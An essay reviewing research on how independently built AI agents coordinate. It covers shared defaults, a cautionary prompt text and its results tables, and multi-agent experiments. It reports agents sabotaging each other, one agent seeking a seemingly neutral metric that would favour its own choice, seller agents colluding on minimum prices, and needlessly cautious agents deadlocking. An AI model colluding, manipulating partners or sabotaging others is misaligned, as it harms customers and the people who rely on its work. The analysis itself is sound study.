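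No list can cover every choice that agents will meet, though. A general procedure, such as sorting both sets of names alphabetically and matching the first with the first, would cover more choices. Agents tried this in Cat and Dog and failed because some put "on" before "off". A usable version would have to specify the language, the sorting order and the names to sort. Even then, it could not help agents that see different names for the same thing.

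Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI research usually treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, even though deploying a system changes the world it has to work in. They describe cooperation as a process in which interdependent actors select an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, a list of defaults could go out of date as people and agents adapt to it.

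Developers could revise the list of defaults, but agents using the old version would then fail to match agents using the new one. Specific defaults are therefore most promising for choices that recur often and rarely need to change, such as units, date formats and the meaning of status labels.

### A rule for when not to trust a default

Hayler and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, suggest that developers agree on something much shorter. Their idea goes back to other-play, Hu and colleagues' training method that ignores arbitrary labels. Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule independent designers should agree on if their agents will meet in situations nobody can foresee. Their example was self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day. The firms can agree on how their cars should learn to handle these situations without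 having to settle each one in advance.

Hu and colleagues also proved that other-play is stable. If one agent uses it, the other cannot expect to do better with a different learning rule, and no other stable pair of rules gives a higher score. They call this a meta-equilibrium because the players choose learning rules rather than moves. The proof assumes that the options have no labels. A language model's options always come with labels, which sometimes help with coordination, so the guarantee does not carry over to language models.

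A coordination-friendly definition applies the same idea to language models. It is a short text that developers put into the prompts of agents they build independently. Hayler and colleagues keep it simple so that it works with many kinds of agent, and compare it to the "constitutions" of high-level rules that some developers use to make models safer.

Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention, and gives two tests. An action fails the first if it uses a signalling code that a different, equivalent code could replace. It fails the second if it relies on roles that the players could just as well swap. They add that most actions rely on some convention, so the agent has to judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the first test because "on means dog" would work equally well, while removing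 the wall passes both tests.

The next table shows how this text changed the results when copies of a model played together. Each cell gives the figure without the text, then the figure with it.

| Game | Failures, Grok 4.1 Fast | Failures, GPT-5.2 | Average score, Grok 4.1 Fast | Average score, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% | −0.8 → 5.0 | 4.5 → 5.0 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 82.7 → 50.0 |
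| Ad-hoc, scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% | 7.4 → 8.2 | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% | 7.8 → 7.8 | 7.9 → 7.2 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% | −149.7 → −15.9 | −13.0 → −13.7 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% | −5.6 → −5.9 | −8.9 → −8.4 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
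| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% | 6.1 → 6.3 | 7.2 → 6.9 |

Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Grok's improvements in Cat and Dog, the Matrix Game and both versions of Tiny Hanabi are far too large to be chance. GPT-5.2's improvements are less certain. In the Matrix Game, for example, it failed in only six fewer of every hundred games, and it failed more often in the original Tiny Hanabi.

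The text had also made every pairing of different models in Cat and Dog choose safely. When Hayler and colleagues instead gave the models worked examples of good coordination in three other games, pairings of different models averaged 4.8, up from 2.9 without help. But individual pairings ranged from −1 to 7, so some agents were evidently still gambling on the light. With five games per pairing, the gain from the examples may also be due to chance.

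### The cost of refusing a convention

The lower failure rates in the two ad-hoc games are misleading. A game counts as a failure if the pair scores 49.5 or less, and a pair that takes the safe option in all ten rounds scores 50. The copies therefore avoided failure by half a point while giving up much of what they had earned before.

They gave up a lot of points in the simpler of the two. Suppose Alice shows a square for blue, and Bob, not knowing what it means, guesses. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, but either way both players then know the code. They earn 10 points in each of the nine remaining rounds and finish with 100 or 80, both well above 50. The hand-written text doesn't account for the history that players have by the second round, when the code is no longer arbitrary.

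In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, so one has to cross first. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. With the text, Grok's failure rate doubled, yet its average score improved greatly. A single collapse in 50 games would lower the average by 20 points, so the collapses must have stopped altogether. The new failures came from each player waiting for the other to go. The text included a warning against roles that could be swapped, but this game requires such roles.

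Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to relying on a convention the partner may not share. That seems right for a bridge that can collapse, but it is less convincing for the ten-round game, where a misunderstanding does little harm and the players can correct it immediately.

### Programs that follow the rule unevenly

The text had less effect on code agents. These are the average scores when programs by different models played together:

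| Game | Without the text | With the text | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.51 | 4.46 | 5 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | 25.5 | 36.2 | 50 |
| Ad-hoc, scrambled signals | 51.2 | 43.7 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 6.48 | 6.55 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 9.53 | 7.10 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, the failure rate fell from 51% to 1%. But programs written with the text averaged less than the safe option's payoff in all five games, while programs written without it averaged more than that payoff in two.

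The symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi shows what went wrong. If every program had given up the alphabetical code, the average would have been 8. Programs by Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged exactly 8 with themselves, while those by Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.67, so they must have kept using a code. The models were given the same text but differed on whether pairing A with 1 counted as arbitrary. Models that share a rule still have to coordinate on when it applies.

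More precise wording might help, and software can search for it. Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 propose texts and tested them on programs that Grok 4.1 Fast had written for the games Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. A separate step revised or rejected programs that broke the proposed rule. New proposals then started from the texts that made independently written programs work best together.

The winning text is a single sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written version. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations and to avoid those that need a partner to guess "one specific unstated rationale". Although the search used only programs, this text worked better than the hand-written one when Grok played as a text agent. Programs written by different models also cooperated slightly better with it. But neither text improved text agents' scores in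 the small version of Hanabi.

### Whether one developer should go first

Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers can agree on a shared text. Cat and Dog suggests that one developer might benefit from adopting it alone. Suppose a cautious agent removes the wall when it plays Alice and stops for 0.5 points when it plays Bob and sees only the light. A signalling agent uses the light as Alice and guesses as Bob. If each plays both roles equally often, and p is again the chance that two signalling agents read the light the same way, the average scores are:

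| | Partner is cautious | Partner signals |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 5 | 2.75 |
| Signalling agent | 2.75 | 20p − 10 |

Caution is always better with a cautious partner, and it is better with a signalling partner as long as p is below about 0.64. The programs from different labs had a p of about 0.47, so a developer could have gained by switching to caution without waiting for the others.

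If p were above 0.64, adopting the rule would itself be a coordination game. Up to 0.75, everyone would do better if all agents were cautious, but no developer would gain by switching alone. Above 0.75, the shared code would work better than caution. A rule for distrusting defaults is therefore most useful where agents have no common default, and a developer needs to estimate p to know whether they have one.

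### Letting agents talk

Agents that can exchange messages don't have to guess what a light means, and communication can also help them divide up work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. One model's agents found 266 flaws with the forum, compared with 21 for agents that searched separately. The forum group used about four times as much computing and could look in more places, and the two groups were similarly efficient in the parts they both searched. But only 12 flaws were found by both groups, and the agents on the forum had learned to specialize in different types of flaw.

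Agents that talk to each other can still agree on the worse option. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

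A party that proposes how to settle a dispute can bias the result. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. At first they sabotaged each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, and in several the agents held a contest to decide which language to keep. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a measure of performance that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust.

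When agents have no time or channel for discussion, as when two cars meet at a narrow passage, a protocol can specify in advance who goes first. If agents can talk, messages have an advantage over silent defaults because people can read them afterwards and see what the agents agreed on and why.

### Assigned roles and deliberate variety

When copies of a model need to act differently, a rule tied to a role or a private number can help them, but a better shared default cannot. In the dining philosophers problem, telling odd- and even-numbered philosophers to start with different forks ended the deadlocks. Having an outside party assign the roles also solves the problem that the coordination-friendly definition caused on the bridge, because neither player has to assume that the other would choose the same roles.

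Roles work less well when the task is too complicated to divide neatly in advance. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a "CEO" agent that assigned work. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad.

The model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were included in the finished version, often because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. So roles may be most useful for simple, repeated conflicts, such as who goes first, while larger projects require agents that can adjust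 as the work changes.

A developer could also make agents more varied in general, for example by using several models. This would reduce collisions in anti-coordination games but make it harder for agents to match when they need to. A private number is easier to control, because the developer can instruct agents to use it only when they need to differ.

### When agreement is the problem

Better coordination among agents isn't always good for everyone else. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of making a bad choice. On average, one will make it whether or not they think alike. All ten will almost never make it together if they choose independently, but they will 10% of the time if they always choose the same way. A bank or a power company might cope with one failure but not with ten at once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could communicate settled on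 the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply lowered their total rewards.

Customers can also lose when sellers coordinate. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost sold goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down almost to the wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

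This shows that cutting off messages doesn't stop agents from coordinating, but it doesn't show that a shared default caused the coordination. A group of different models might also have matched prices by watching the same board, but the experiment didn't include one. Identical prices don't prove collusion either, since sellers that compete fiercely can also charge the same price. The profit margin would distinguish the two cases, but Anthropic reports only that the prices matched. Anyone who designs defaults to help agents agree should still test them in markets, where agreement can harm people outside the game.

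Shared defaults could also let copies of a model act together in ways that nobody asked for.

A designed default might also favour one language or culture. If developers agreed to sort names alphabetically in English, agents working in German would have to translate before they could decide whether the light meant a dog. A model can do that easily, but a person guessing what the model will do may not think of it. An agreed meeting place or typical food could also favour one culture. Cultural defaults that training produces by accident have this problem too, but choosing them deliberately would make them harder to change and make somebody responsible for them.

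### Who could set a default for everyone

Almost anyone could choose a date format or the meaning of a signal light, provided that the others follow. No one is worse off under one option than another, so a standards body could toss a coin. The choice becomes harder to justify when the options favour different parties.

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, examines this harder case by treating the agents that developers deploy as moves in a game between those developers. The game usually has several equilibria, and an agent that plays its part in one can do very badly against an agent that plays its part in another. This may happen even when two labs both train their agents to be fair. In one of Clifton's examples, taking turns gives one player an average of 1.75 points and the other 0.5, while a different schedule gives both the same. An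 agent that treats taking turns as fair and one that requires equal payoffs could end up in the conflict both were trying to avoid, even though each had behaved well in its own lab's tests.

The agents' beliefs about each other can also conflict. Clifton describes an agent that makes a threat because it overestimates how seriously the other will take it. The other doesn't give in, and the first carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. They would have avoided this outcome if they had started from the same estimate.

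Clifton argues that developers should coordinate before they deploy their agents. They could build one agent together, choose compatible agents, or at least agree on a procedure for the highest-stakes encounters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* adds that developers are better placed to solve this coordination problem than the AI systems that come after them, and that people cannot safely leave it to those systems. As first steps, it suggests making developers more aware of the problem and helping them reach agreements.

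An agreement among developers would be practical because they control training, but it would be less clearly legitimate because the people their agents bargain with would have no say in it. Rival companies that agreed on how their agents set prices might also break competition law. A public standards process could include users and regulators, though it would move more slowly than the release of new models. A compromise would let developers settle technical choices among themselves but require wider consent for defaults that determine who gets more.

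### What published specifications can settle

Some labs already publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models that power its products. It can make those models consistent with one another, but its defaults could help in cross-play with another lab's models only if that lab adopted them too.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec added a default that models should follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This default gives a model a reason to use an existing convention, such as the local date format, even if its training favours another. It cannot settle a choice that has no norm, such as what the light means in Cat and Dog.

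OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, but judgment led Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to read the light in opposite ways, each treating its own reading as natural. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. Good character would not settle this kind of choice either, since two equally honest and helpful agents can still use opposite codes.

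Letting users change defaults creates another difficulty. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec's guidelines remain weak defaults, which a user can override implicitly. This is sensible for tone or length, which affect only the user. But a coordination default works only if the partner can rely on it, so if a user changes one, the agent would need a way to tell its partner.

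OpenAI has also been wary of setting rules for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company's models obeyed instructions according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That concern applies to how two agents should divide a profit, but hardly to what a light means.

A communication protocol could avoid some of these questions by leaving the choice open until agents meet. For example, it could then give each agent a random number and let the one with the lower number choose the code or go first. Developers would have to agree only on this procedure, and neither side would gain an advantage from it over many encounters.
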